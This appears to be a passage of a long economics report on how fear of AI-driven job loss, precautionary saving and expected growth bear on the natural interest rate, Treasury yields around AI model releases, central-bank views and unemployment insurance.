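In Ravn and Sterk's model, the loop between saving and unemployment almost vanishes if firms cut prices quickly, because customers can then buy as much as before with less money. But Den Haan and colleagues show that falling prices make a downturn worse if wages do not fall too. If people expect prices to keep falling, the real interest rate also rises when the central bank cannot cut its rate further.

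Flexible wages limit the rise in unemployment. In Ravn and Sterk's model, unemployment rises less than a quarter as much when workers and firms have equal bargaining power as it does when wages are rigid. Everyone's pay falls together in the model, so the pay cuts don't add to any one worker's risk. AI may instead cut pay sharply in some occupations and raise it in others. A clerk who could lose half her salary would still want to save more.

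If displaced workers recover all of their lost income in new jobs, the problem that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe disappears. If they end up earning more than before, firms automate too little, and a subsidy would make more sense than a tax. New work has often followed automation, but it can arrive years later or need skills that displaced workers do not have. It also has to be visible to reassure people who are still employed. Jobs for electricians at data centres may keep national unemployment low, but a claims clerk in her forties who still expects a long search and lower pay if she is laid off has reason to keep saving.

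## What models predict for interest rates

How far a central bank can cut interest rates depends on the future path of the natural rate, which AI could raise or lower. The direction depends on how much workers save as a precaution, how much firms borrow, and how many people expect AI to make them richer and therefore save less.

### Why uninsured risk lowers the rate

In the earlier two-period example, a person earns 100 now and will later earn 100 with probability 0.8 or 50 with probability 0.2. Suppose everyone is in this position. As in Wang's model, the interest rate has to fall until each person is content to spend exactly what she earns. With logarithmic utility, the Euler condition gives

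1 + r = (1/100) ÷ (0.8/100 + 0.2/50) = 0.833.

If the two periods are ten years apart, the interest rate is −1.8% a year. It would be about −1.05% if everyone were sure of earning 90 later, so uncertainty lowers the rate by roughly another 0.8 percentage points.

Huggett's *The Risk-Free Rate in Heterogeneous-Agent, Incomplete-Insurance Economies* (1990) uses a multi-period model to explain why safe American assets had paid an average real return below 1%, when standard models predicted much more. People's earnings rise and fall at different times, so those with low earnings borrow from those with high earnings. They cannot buy insurance, and they can borrow only up to a credit limit. In the version published in 1993, the interest rate would be about 4.2% with full insurance. Without insurance, it is 4.0% when people can borrow up to eighteen months' average income, and 2.3% when they can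 borrow only nine months'. A tighter limit lowers the rate because it reduces borrowing and gives people more reason to hold a reserve.

In Huggett's model, savers can only lend to one another. Aiyagari's model adds firms that turn savings into buildings and machines, so extra saving increases the amount of capital and lowers the return on it. That return must be below the rate at which people discount the future, because if the two were equal, impatience would no longer restrain saving, and people facing risk would add to their wealth without limit.

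Without growth, a country in Aiyagari's model saves just enough in the long run to replace the capital that wears out. Its saving rate is then αδ/(r+δ), where α is capital's share of output, δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, and r is the return on capital after depreciation. At Aiyagari's values of 0.36 for α and 0.08 for δ, and the 4.2% return that would hold with full insurance, the saving rate is 23.7%. *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving* estimates that precaution adds under 3 percentage points for ordinary earnings risk and 7 to 14 points for very variable and persistent earnings. By the formula, 3 extra points of saving lower the return to 2.8%, 7 points to 1.4%, and 14 points to slightly below zero.

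These figures assume that people work the same hours however much they have saved. People with large savings may choose to work less, and if they cut their hours enough, the country can end up with less capital than it would have with full insurance.

### Growth against individual risk

A formula that follows from the work of Constantinides and Duffie (1996), in *Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers*, brings growth and risk together:

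r = ρ + γg − (γ(γ+1)/2)(σ² + y²).

Here ρ is impatience, γ is risk aversion and g is average growth in spending per person. Both σ and y measure risk as yearly standard deviations, σ for shocks that affect everyone's spending at once and y for permanent shocks to a single household's spending.

Each point of growth raises the rate by γ points, because people who expect to be richer value a later dollar less and want to borrow against their future income. Risk lowers the rate through prudence. By Kimball's approximation, individual risk affects saving about as much as a certain loss of (γ+1)/2 × y². Each point of certain loss lowers the rate by γ points, so risk lowers it by about γ(γ+1)/2 × y², which is the last term.

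With γ = 2, one extra percentage point of growth adds 2 points to r, and the last term becomes 3(σ² + y²). If impatience is 2%, growth is 2%, economy-wide risk σ is 2% and individual risk y is 10%, then r = 2 + 4 − 0.1 − 3, or about 2.9%. Individual risk lowers r by 3 points and economy-wide risk by only 0.1. If y rises from 10% to 12%, r falls by about 1.3 points.

| Individual risk, y | Interest rate | Extra yearly growth that would bring the rate back to 2.9% |
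|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | none |
| 12% | 1.6% | 0.7 points |
| 15% | −0.9% | 1.9 points |
| 20% | −6.1% | 4.5 points |

Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI will displace one worker in 11. If the displacement is spread evenly over five years, each worker has a 1.8% chance a year of losing her job to AI. On the pessimistic assumption that this halves her pay for good, the yearly variance rises by 0.018 × 0.982 × 0.25, or 0.0045, which raises y from 10% to about 12%. If she instead loses the 12% that Davis and von Wachter found, the variance hardly changes and r falls by less than a tenth of a point. The prediction for interest rates therefore depends much more on how large and lasting the losses are than on how many people suffer them.

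The formula depends on the strong assumptions that everybody has the same preferences and that individual shocks are permanent, follow a bell curve, and are no larger in bad years than in good ones. The permanence of the shocks matters most. Earlier models with short-lived shocks found little effect on asset returns because people could get through a bad year on their savings. In Constantinides and Duffie's model, nobody gains by trading, so every household spends all its income.

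Real households are better protected against income shocks than the formula assumes. Blundell, Pistaferri and Preston estimate that 64% of a permanent change in income reaches spending, so the rise in income risk from 10% to 12% would lower r by about 0.5 points instead of 1.3. But the formula also assumes that shocks follow a bell curve, which understates the effect on r because variance doesn't fully capture people's fear of rare, severe losses like those AI may cause. For a 1.8% yearly chance of halved spending, the formula lowers r by 1.3 points, while averaging marginal utility directly lowers it by about 3.5.

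### When people expect AI to transform the economy

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates should rise today if people expect AI either to raise world economic growth above 30% a year or to cause human extinction because it does not share human goals. In both cases, people have less reason to save, since they expect to be much richer or to be dead. With logarithmic utility and 1% impatience, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction works like extra impatience and adds about one percentage point.

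To test the link with growth, they used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and professional forecasts for 89 countries. Ten-year real rates tended to be higher when expected growth was higher. But growth forecasts usually change by only fractions of a percentage point, so the 31% figure extrapolates far beyond the data.

Chow and colleagues discuss several exceptions. The rate could fall if AI made some possible futures richer and others poorer, because people give more weight to the poor ones. In a version with uninsured individual risk, which they take from Werning, the risk lowers the rate by a fixed amount, and growth raises it by as much as it would without that risk. The risk that matters is the one faced by the household that most wants to save, so in a model where nobody can borrow, a worried minority like the claims clerk could set the rate for everyone. In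 practice, other people also borrow and lend, which reduces her influence on the rate.

In the formula with γ = 2, y would have to rise from 10% to about 44% to offset the effect on interest rates of growth jumping from 2% to 30%. Gradual automation might bring something closer to half a point of extra growth, and a rise in y from 10% to about 11.5% would offset that.

New products could also weaken the argument. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can bring more of what people already buy, or things they cannot buy today. A person who expects medicines that add healthy decades to her life has a reason to save for them, even if she expects to be rich. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep the value of a future dollar high. If so, expecting fast growth would leave rates unchanged.

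*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) adds a reason to save that raises interest rates instead of lowering them. In the model, AI takes over all human work on an unknown date, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. Households then control the AI, and collect the wages people used to earn, in proportion to the capital they own on that date.

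Suppose every household has $240,000 of capital, and the wages at stake are worth $1.2 million per household. Another $1,000 of capital would then bring a household about $5,000 more of those wages. If the chance of the change coming this year is 2%, the expected gain is $100, or 10% on top of the ordinary return. This ignores that an extra dollar would matter less in a much richer world, but it shows why the effect is large. In Maresca's main case, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% when wealth brings no claim on AI's earnings.

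Because all households save more, none gains a larger share of AI labour. The extra capital lowers the return that firms pay to use it, but lenders still demand a high interest rate because lending means giving up the claim on AI labour that owning capital would have brought. More saving therefore doesn't lower interest rates as it usually would.

Maresca's households all start out equal, so they end up with equal shares and face no individual income risk. The model therefore has no precautionary saving like the clerk's. The clerk is also unlikely to hold her reserve in the assets that win the contest, since she wants money she can spend next year. If she puts it in a bank deposit, she adds to the supply of loans and lowers rates. Maresca took the odds of transformative AI from people who follow the field closely and notes that the average household probably expects much less change. In the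 model, AI takes over all human work at once, which fits a sudden transition better than a gradual one.

### Who moves up and who owns the machines

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) adds automation to an economy like Aiyagari's. Workers are low-skilled or high-skilled, can move between the two groups, and cannot insure against moving down. Firms choose how much to automate. Automation takes paid tasks from low-skilled workers and makes high-skilled workers more productive.

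Bayraktar compares two scenarios. In the adverse scenario, low-skilled workers lose most of their tasks, moving up becomes harder and old equipment goes out of date quickly. The productivity-led scenario reduces those losses and assumes larger gains. The last figure for the return on capital below comes from applying Bayraktar's equations to the reported totals.

| | No automation | Adverse scenario | Productivity-led scenario |
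|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.40 | 1.09 | 2.01 |
| Household consumption | 1.25 | 0.61 | 1.47 |
| Capital | 2.54 | 2.04 | 4.14 |
| Pay of a low-skilled worker | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Pay of a high-skilled worker | 1.12 | 1.59 | 2.12 |
| Return on capital | 13.8% | 0.1% | 10.6% |

The returns start high because Bayraktar assumes that people discount the future at 15% a year, so only the direction of change is informative. The return falls in both scenarios. In the productivity-led scenario, capital grows faster than output, so each unit earns less. In the adverse scenario, there is less capital, and the return falls mainly because equipment wears out or becomes obsolete at 19% a year instead of 6%. Interest rates could therefore be low in either a boom or a collapse.

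Income risk grows in both scenarios. A worker who drops from the high-skilled group to the low-skilled one loses 40% of her pay without automation, 77% in the productivity-led scenario and 91% in the adverse one. Bayraktar does not report how much of the change in saving is precautionary.

Workers' chance of becoming high-skilled has a large effect on the return on capital. In the adverse scenario, 31% of workers are high-skilled and the return is 0.1%. If AI instead helps people acquire skills, with the same amount of automation, the high-skilled share rises to 69%, consumption nearly doubles to 1.16 and the return rises to 3.5%. Bayraktar chose both settings because no study has measured how AI affects movement between skill levels.

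Ownership has little effect on the totals. When the share of automation profits going to domestic households rises from zero to 60%, consumption in the adverse scenario increases by only 1.5%. Ownership does affect which households are protected. Even in the productivity-led scenario, low-skilled households with little wealth spend 17% less than they would without automation, because they own almost none of the capital that benefits.

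Bayraktar also places the current American economy close to the line between the two scenarios, slightly on the adverse side. This depends on the assumption that exposed workers lose 2.5 cents of pay for every dollar of AI profit. At 2 cents, the economy would fall on the other side. All of these results compare long-run outcomes and don't cover the years in between, when workers would be building their reserves.

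### Saving, wages and the natural rate

Workers' savings may help to pay for the machines that replace them. In Edhan and Hellman (2026), *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, workers and the owners of capital and AI each save a fixed share of their income. For example, if workers earn 60 and save 5% of it, owners earn 40 and save 30%, and continued automation requires 14 of investment, owners supply 12 and workers' savings must cover the rest. If automation shifts income until each group earns 50, owners save 15 and can finance the investment alone. Edhan and Hellman call this point "breakaway". Automation that cuts wages too quickly before then can undermine its own financing. Because the saving shares are fixed, workers in the model don't save more when they fear losing income. If they did, and saved 10% instead of 5%, they would provide more of the money for automation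 in its early years.

After such a shift, owners save more than workers would have, which is also why the natural rate eventually falls in Fornaro and Wolf's model. American history loosely fits that pattern. Sophia Cho and John Williams of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compare the natural rate with labour's share of business income in *The R*–Labor Share Nexus* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). From 1970 to 2000 the natural rate was 2.5% to 4% and labour's share was 60% to 65%. They have since fallen to about 1% and 55%. In the long run, a natural rate one percentage point higher goes with a labour share about 2.5 points higher.

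Cho and Williams used the natural rate to predict labour's share. If the relationship they found also holds in reverse, a three-point fall in labour's share caused by AI would lower the natural rate by a little over a point. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a fall of that size lowers the long-run return by 0.8 points. Cho and Williams warn that other forces may drive both the natural rate and labour's share. The relationship held up when they allowed for a common downward trend, which makes pure coincidence less likely. But AI could still break it, because faster growth would normally raise both measures, whereas AI might raise growth while lowering labour's share.

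### What central bankers expect

Barr (2026), a Federal Reserve governor, argued in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that AI would probably raise the natural rate. His main reasons were that firms would want more capital and that households expecting better pay would save less. He had already raised his own long-run estimate modestly and thought the AI boom "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates".

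The second reason is the reverse of expected-loss saving. Workers save less, but only if they expect their incomes to rise. Barr gave this reason for the case in which AI raises productivity and wages for a long time. In the same speech he described a "jobless boom", in which layoffs soar and a large part of the population cannot find work. People who expected that future would save more.

Even without a jobless boom, higher risk could affect interest rates more than faster growth does. Barr cited an estimate that AI will add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. If spending grew faster by the same amount, the formula with γ = 2 would add 0.6 to 1.8 points to the interest rate. A rise in individual risk from 10% to between 11% and 12.6% would cancel that increase.

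In a March 2026 speech, Philadelphia Fed president Paulson assumed that growth has a much weaker effect on interest rates. Her long-run policy rate, which includes 2% inflation, would be about 2.5% if productivity growth falls back to between 1% and 1.5% a year, 3.1% if it is about 2.25%, and perhaps 3.5% if AI permanently lifts it above that. One percentage point of growth therefore adds roughly 0.6 points to her rate, compared with 2 in the formula. On her figures, a much smaller rise in income risk would offset the effect of AI-driven growth on rates.

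Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, has argued for lower rates. *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet* (Schmedders, 2026) recounts his argument, made before he took office, that AI could become a powerful force for lower inflation. If AI lets firms produce more with the same workers and equipment, the economy can grow faster without pushing up prices, and the central bank has room to cut rates. His argument concerns inflation, so it does not contradict Barr's claim that the natural rate will rise. The practical disagreement is over whether production or spending increases first. If firms and households spend in anticipation of AI's gains, prices rise before the gains arrive. If workers are too worried to spend, demand lags behind production, which strengthens Warsh's case for cuts.

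So far, spending on AI has come first. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, calls Warsh's view a long-run bet, made while AI is clearly adding to inflation. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reports that by 16 November Warsh was also warning of job losses and of a fall in share prices that could raise unemployment. Warsh did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blamed data centres for faster price rises and had signalled support for further rate increases.

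Stephen Miran argued for lower rates on different grounds. In *Nonmonetary Forces and Appropriate Monetary Policy*, a September 2025 speech he gave as a Fed governor, Miran (2025) complained that officials gave the natural rate too little attention when using the Taylor rule, a formula that sets the policy rate from inflation, the natural rate and the amount of slack in the economy. He believed the natural rate had fallen, chiefly because lower immigration slowed population growth and tariff revenue added to national saving. His argument did not rely on AI, but precautionary saving would also lower the natural rate by adding to national saving. Under the Taylor rule, a one-point fall in the natural rate lowers the recommended policy rate by one point.

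The Fed may learn only slowly who is right, because nobody can observe the natural rate directly. Williams, who also heads the New York Fed, said in May 2026 that people adjust their growth expectations gradually after a permanent change in productivity, and that the economy at first behaves as it would after "a temporary increase in productivity growth" (Reuters, *Fed’s Williams*, 2026). People save part of a gain they think is temporary, so the natural rate may rise little at first even if Barr is right about where it ends up. Bond markets may not help the Fed find out sooner. Cho and Williams (2025), in *Are Financial Markets Good Predictors of R‑Star?*, found that market-based measures of the natural rate added nothing to economic models' predictions of future real rates.

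Paulson would give more weight to the risk of overheating while inflation is above 2%. In the late 1990s, the Fed under Alan Greenspan held rates steady through a boom in information technology, and inflation stayed low. But inflation was about 2% when Greenspan started. It was 2.8% when Paulson spoke and had been above target for years. If fear of AI has lowered the natural rate, her caution would leave policy tighter than she intends.

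## What bond prices show around AI news

Investors trade US government bonds (Treasuries) every working day, so bond prices can respond to AI news long before any change in saving appears in the national accounts. A Treasury that pays $100 in ten years costs $67.56 if investors want a return of 4% a year, and $68.21 if they will accept 3.9%. This return is the bond's yield, and it falls when buyers bid up the price. The drop from 4% to 3.9% is ten basis points, each a hundredth of a percentage point.

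The release of a more capable AI model should lower bond yields if it makes people want more savings to fall back on. If it makes them expect to be rich, yields should rise, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue. Economists have tested this by looking at yields around the dates when AI companies released models. Most found that yields fell, but they disagree about why.

### How an event study works

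An event study compares prices shortly before and after a dated piece of news. Yields move every day for many reasons, so researchers need to know how big a change is normal. Suppose the ten-year yield fell by an average of 10 basis points around 30 releases. Researchers can calculate the average change around 30 other dates chosen at random, and repeat this thousands of times. If only 2% of the random sets show a change that extreme, chance is an unlikely explanation.

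The researcher also has to choose how many days to include. A few days may miss the effect of news that leaked early or that investors took time to understand, but several weeks will also include the effects of inflation reports, elections and bank failures.

The best-known study is Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which has been through several versions. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It tracks yields for 15 or 30 trading days before and after each release. More than half of the dates fall in 2025, so many of these periods overlap. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that adds up the effects of all the releases close to a given day.

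### Yields fell around model releases

Long-term Treasury yields fell around AI model releases, by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries also fell. The declines usually began 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Leaks could explain this timing, since some outside experts had early access to the models, but so could unrelated events.

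The evidence is stronger for the 15 trading days on either side of a release than for the 30 on either side. After adjusting for the number of bonds they tested, Andrews and Farboodi calculated that random dates would give a result this extreme about 4% of the time for the shorter period and 13% for the longer one. A second test, which kept the release dates but shifted the yield data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days, gave 8% and 15%.

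Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news about AI progress from bad, using Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive. For 17 releases, the typical forecast moved to an earlier date, and for 13 it moved to a later one. Yields fell more around the 17 releases, and random dates matched that result only 0.7% of the time with the shorter period and 4% with the longer one. Yields did not change measurably around the other 13 releases.

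Andrews and Farboodi suggest that yields did not rise after disappointing releases because those releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the average chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by 0.5 percentage points around these releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

The result changed little when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any single release or controlled for economic surprises and stock market volatility, but it lost statistical significance when they dropped certain pairs or trios of releases. Neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips that several AI companies use, moved unusually for more than short stretches. This is puzzling because if releases changed investors' views of AI enough to move government bonds, one would expect Nvidia's shares to react.

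### Open and closed models

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added more open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Its sample had 23 open releases and 24 releases of closed models, whose developers keep the inner workings private, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their main models. Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. Across all 47 releases, the average effect was close to zero.

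The fall around closed releases held up better in further tests than the rise around open ones. Neither the models' performance nor Chinese companies' preference for open releases explained the difference between closed and open releases. Björkegren also found no clear difference between releases that moved the forecast date of general AI earlier and those that moved it later, although this split is central to Andrews and Farboodi's results. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, which publish open models, their pattern weakened but remained.

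Fear of losing work doesn't easily explain Björkegren's result. An open model can replace a claims clerk as well as a closed one can, often at a lower price, so both should make the clerk want to save. Björkegren suggests, without testing either idea, that investors may think open models spread the gains more widely or lead more firms to borrow and invest.

### The natural rate fell on AI days and rose on others

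A long-term yield has two main parts, the average short-term rate that investors expect over the life of the bond and the term premium, which is the extra return they want for holding a long-term bond. The natural rate affects the expected short-term rate, but yields can also fall because the term premium falls, so a fall in yields does not by itself mean that the natural rate has fallen.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, estimated the natural rate daily with four statistical models that remove the term premium. They added up the changes in each estimate from the day before each of 26 AI release dates to the day after, and found total declines of 23 to 35 basis points. The same estimates rose by 96 to 147 basis points from their low points in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

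The rise is hard to explain. News about government budgets accounts for about a fifth of it, and the estimates also fell around Federal Reserve meetings. Much of the increase came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the first date on the AI list, so AI news could not have caused that part.

Christensen and Rudebusch criticise the longer periods that Andrews and Farboodi use, because unrelated news can distort the results. Their own three-day results are less exposed to this problem and support the basic finding, but not strongly, since only one of the four declines in the natural rate is statistically significant at the 5% level. The lower natural rate also explains only a quarter to a third of the total fall in ten-year yields on inflation-protected Treasuries on the same days, which was about 97 basis points.

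### What investors would have to believe

Andrews and Farboodi looked at the real interest rates that bond prices imply for ten or more years ahead. These rates fell by about 10 basis points more around the average AI model release than around other dates. They used a simple economic model, in which one household does all the country's spending, to work out what change in beliefs could explain the fall.

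The first two rows of the table give their results. The third applies the same risk aversion (γ = 2) to workers who cannot insure their pay, and keeps average spending unchanged.

| Change in beliefs | Needed for the average release | Needed for all 30 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth in national consumption | 0.05 points a year | 1.5 points a year |
| Lower yearly chance of human extinction or of unlimited abundance | 0.1 points | 2.9 points |
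| Higher yearly chance that a worker's spending halves for good | 0.05 points | 1.5 points |

If slower expected growth were the explanation, the 30 releases together would have removed about three-quarters of the 2% yearly growth assumed in the earlier interest-rate formula. It would be strange for investors to become this pessimistic mainly when AI was progressing faster than forecasters expected, and for share prices to barely move.

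If extinction or unlimited abundance seems less likely, people have more reason to save, and yields fall. But for the combined annual probability of these outcomes to drop by 2.9 percentage points, investors must have initially put it at at least 2.9%, or about 59% over thirty years.

Andrews and Farboodi also test directly whether changing fears of extinction explain the bond price movements. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative price. But around the releases, ordinary Treasuries with maturities of nine years or more gained value relative to inflation-protected ones, so these fears cannot be the whole explanation.

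**Better public finances.** Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue grows with the economy and most public spending does not. They cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. By their calculation, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of $32 trillion of debt and lower yields by about 70 basis points. At that rate, a 10-basis-point fall in yields around a release would require only 0.014 percentage points of extra growth, which is far more plausible than the changes in the table.

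The price of insurance against a US government default should fall if the debt becomes safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price around the releases, which is evidence against this explanation. The effect of debt on interest rates also looks smaller in other work. Bhatt, Diercks and colleagues (2026), in *The Causal Effect of Debt on Interest Rates*, estimate that a one-percentage-point increase in expected debt relative to GDP raises the natural rate by 1 to 2 basis points and the ten-year term premium by 2 to 3.

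The CBO expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth and make GDP 1% larger by 2036, according to KfW (2026), a German state-owned bank. That would lower debt by roughly two percentage points of GDP and ten-year yields by 6 to 10 basis points. On Christensen and Rudebusch's AI days, the ordinary ten-year yield fell by about 99 basis points. Better public finances could explain that whole drop only if investors expected AI to add at least one percentage point to growth every year. This rough estimate leaves out gains after 2036, which Kung, Lustig and Paron include.

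Andrews and Farboodi also discuss work by Ricardo Caballero in which AI gains go mostly to wealthy households, which save more of what they receive. This extra saving lowers interest rates even though no one is saving out of worry. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the natural rate eventually falls for a similar reason.

### The job-risk explanation

In July 2026 PIMCO, a large bond investor, examined the real interest rate that bond prices imply for the five years starting five years ahead. The rate had risen by about 100 basis points since January 2023, but it had fallen by a total of about 100 on the 43 days when leading AI companies released significant models. PIMCO explains these falls partly by precautionary saving, since households facing a greater risk of displacement may save more and buy safe assets. Its second reason is better public finances.

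PIMCO found that a lower term premium explained about half of the decline in long-term yields. Precautionary saving could lower the term premium if worried people particularly want long-term bonds, but so could changes in public finances or lower inflation risk. PIMCO offers no data on households, and it holds bonds that gain value when yields fall.

Economic theory supports the idea. Maresca, whose earlier model had interest rates rising to 10% or more, reached the opposite result in a later paper. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. Blockworks, a financial newsletter publisher, explained that people who depend on wages and cannot invest in risky assets save more. Bond yields can fall even when investors expect rapid growth, because these people's spending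 is at risk while shareholders grow richer.

### Why one household cannot show workers' risk

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether uncertainty caused the bond price changes around AI news. They reported in their 2025 abstract that changes in uncertainty about consumption growth ["do not appear to drive our results"]. The 2026 version reaches the same conclusion, and Christensen and Rudebusch cite it when they discuss precautionary saving. But the test covers uncertainty about the whole country's consumption growth, not a worker's uncertainty about her own pay.

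The test relies on uncertainty about growth building up over time. If nobody knows whether growth will be 1% or 3% a year, the gap between the two outcomes is small next year but very large in twenty years. More uncertainty of this kind should therefore lower interest rates most for the most distant years. Andrews and Farboodi found that rates fell by about the same amount for every year they examined, from ten to twenty years ahead.

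Suppose ten clerks each spend $54,000 a year, and investors learn that AI will cut one clerk's spending by half, to $27,000. If the owners of the software spend $27,000 more, national consumption does not change. A single household that did all the nation's spending would therefore have no reason to save as a precaution, but each clerk does, because she has a one-in-ten chance of losing half her standard of living.

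Individual risk can also produce the pattern that Andrews and Farboodi found. If workers face the same chance of a permanent loss of income every year, the risk lowers interest rates by the same amount for every year ahead, which looks the same as slower national growth in their test. The result therefore rules out one kind of precautionary saving but is no evidence for or against the kind that matters most to the clerk.

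For job risk to explain the fall in yields, workers would have to expect an extra 1.5% chance each year of their living standard being halved, well into the 2030s and 2040s (third row of the table). That is close to the 1.8% a year implied by Goldman Sachs's displacement forecast, but the forecast covers only about five years, and most displaced workers lose far less than half their pay. Fear of AI could plausibly explain part of the fall in yields, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

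### Why lower yields do not prove more saving

When one investor buys a Treasury, another investor or the government sells it. If traders all decide that a bond is worth more, its price can rise at once without anyone spending less. Traders may also be acting on a guess about what households will do years from now.

Precautionary saving motives could lower yields without raising total saving. In Wang's model, a stronger desire to save lowers the interest rate but leaves the national saving rate unchanged. Christensen and Rudebusch found no support for the precautionary explanation in saving rates, but this is weak evidence against it because saving rates might not rise even if the explanation were correct, and the saving data are very unreliable.

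Yields also fall when investors move existing savings from shares into bonds, even if households save no more of their income. Morningstar's *Treasury Yields Fall, German Bunds' Tick Higher* (2026) reported that investors sought safety in bonds during a fall in technology shares on 16 November 2026. A month earlier, the ten-year yield had dropped 9 basis points to 5.10% in one day despite two worrying inflation reports. Yardeni's *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (2026) linked that drop to fears that AI would hurt growth.

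Other forces keep yields high. The ten-year yield was 5.07% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026). AI may be one of these forces, because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, expect this borrowing to be large and persistent, adding to the supply of long-term debt that investors must hold. Looking at yields around model release dates may miss much of this effect, since companies announce their building plans and bond sales at other times.

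Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, doubts that AI borrowing has much effect on long-term yields. In early November, AI shares fell as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres, but these yields barely moved. Brooks concludes that government deficits are keeping yields high. His test would miss an effect of AI if two changes cancelled out. Tighter rules would lower yields by reducing AI companies' borrowing, but would also raise yields by slowing automation and giving workers less reason to save.

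## What policy models and evidence say about insurance, taxes and the pace of automation

If government deficits are keeping long-term interest rates high, as Brooks argues, borrowing to help displaced workers will be expensive. But the help would let people hold smaller reserves and spend more, and it would protect people who cannot save. Economists have measured this trade-off for unemployment insurance, and some have asked whether governments should slow automation.

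### Public benefits and private reserves

American states set their own unemployment benefits, so similar workers can expect different amounts if they lose their jobs. Engen and Gruber (2001), in *Unemployment Insurance and Precautionary Saving*, compared these amounts with households' financial assets. They estimated that halving benefits would raise the average worker's assets by 14%, or $241. The effect was larger for workers at higher risk of unemployment and smaller for older workers, as a model of precautionary saving predicts.

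Suppose the claims clerk has $15,000 in savings and, if she lost her job, would receive another $15,000 in benefits (half her pay for 26 weeks, the usual limit in most states). Halving the benefit would cost her $7,500, but on this estimate she would add only about $2,100 to her savings. Insurance also requires less money than private reserves. If one worker in twenty claims the $7,500 each year, insurance costs $375 a year per worker, whereas without it every worker would have to set aside the full $7,500.

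Whang (2015), in *The effects of Hartz IV reform on Precautionary savings*, found a similar trade-off after Germany changed its unemployment benefits in 2005. An extra €1,000 of benefits lowered a household's saving rate by 1.2 to 2 percentage points.

People may save little even when benefits are low. Britain's basic unemployment support is only 14% of average earnings, yet 30% of working-age adults live in families with less than £1,000 in savings, according to *Precautionary tales* (Broome, Mulheirn and Pittaway, 2024). Among the poorest third, the figure is 45%. Like the Danes without a cushion, many of these families probably have too little money to save more.

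### How much benefits steady the economy

Unemployment benefits and income taxes are automatic stabilisers. In a recession, the government pays out more in benefits, and people owe less tax because they earn less, without any new law. McKay and Reis (2015), in *The role of automatic stabilizers in the U.S. business cycle*, simulated an economy with uninsured households and removed these stabilisers to see how much they mattered.

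Cutting unemployment and poverty benefits by 80% raised the variance of output by 6% and the variance of hours worked by 9%. This made the typical swing in output about 3% larger. Total consumption varied slightly less, because households that had lost their public insurance saved more and could draw on those savings in bad years.

In McKay and Reis's model, the stabilisers had little effect on the variance of output in normal times. Cutting benefits, flattening the income tax and reducing other taxes together lowered it by 2%. The effect was small mainly because the central bank was already steadying demand. The stabilisers mattered more when interest rates were near zero and the central bank could not cut them. In a simulated slump under those conditions, consumption initially fell by about 6% with the stabilisers and 8% without them. Among less patient households, who hold little wealth,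 it fell by about 10% with them and 15% without.

These results may understate the value of benefits during an AI slump. McKay and Reis assume that unemployment does not depend on how much people spend, so their model leaves out Ravn and Sterk's loop, in which job fears and weak demand reinforce each other. It also leaves out a drawback of generous benefits, which is that they can make people search less hard for work. In a later paper, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, they calculated that the goal of stabilizing the economy raises the best level of unemployment benefits by 13% of previous pay.

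Benefits matter most to people with no savings. Removing the stabilisers hurt the poorest long-term jobless as much as losing 37% of their consumption would, while well-off households gained the equivalent of a 14% rise in consumption. Most of these effects came from the loss of redistribution and of insurance against personal misfortune, and little came from deeper recessions.

### Insurance against lower pay

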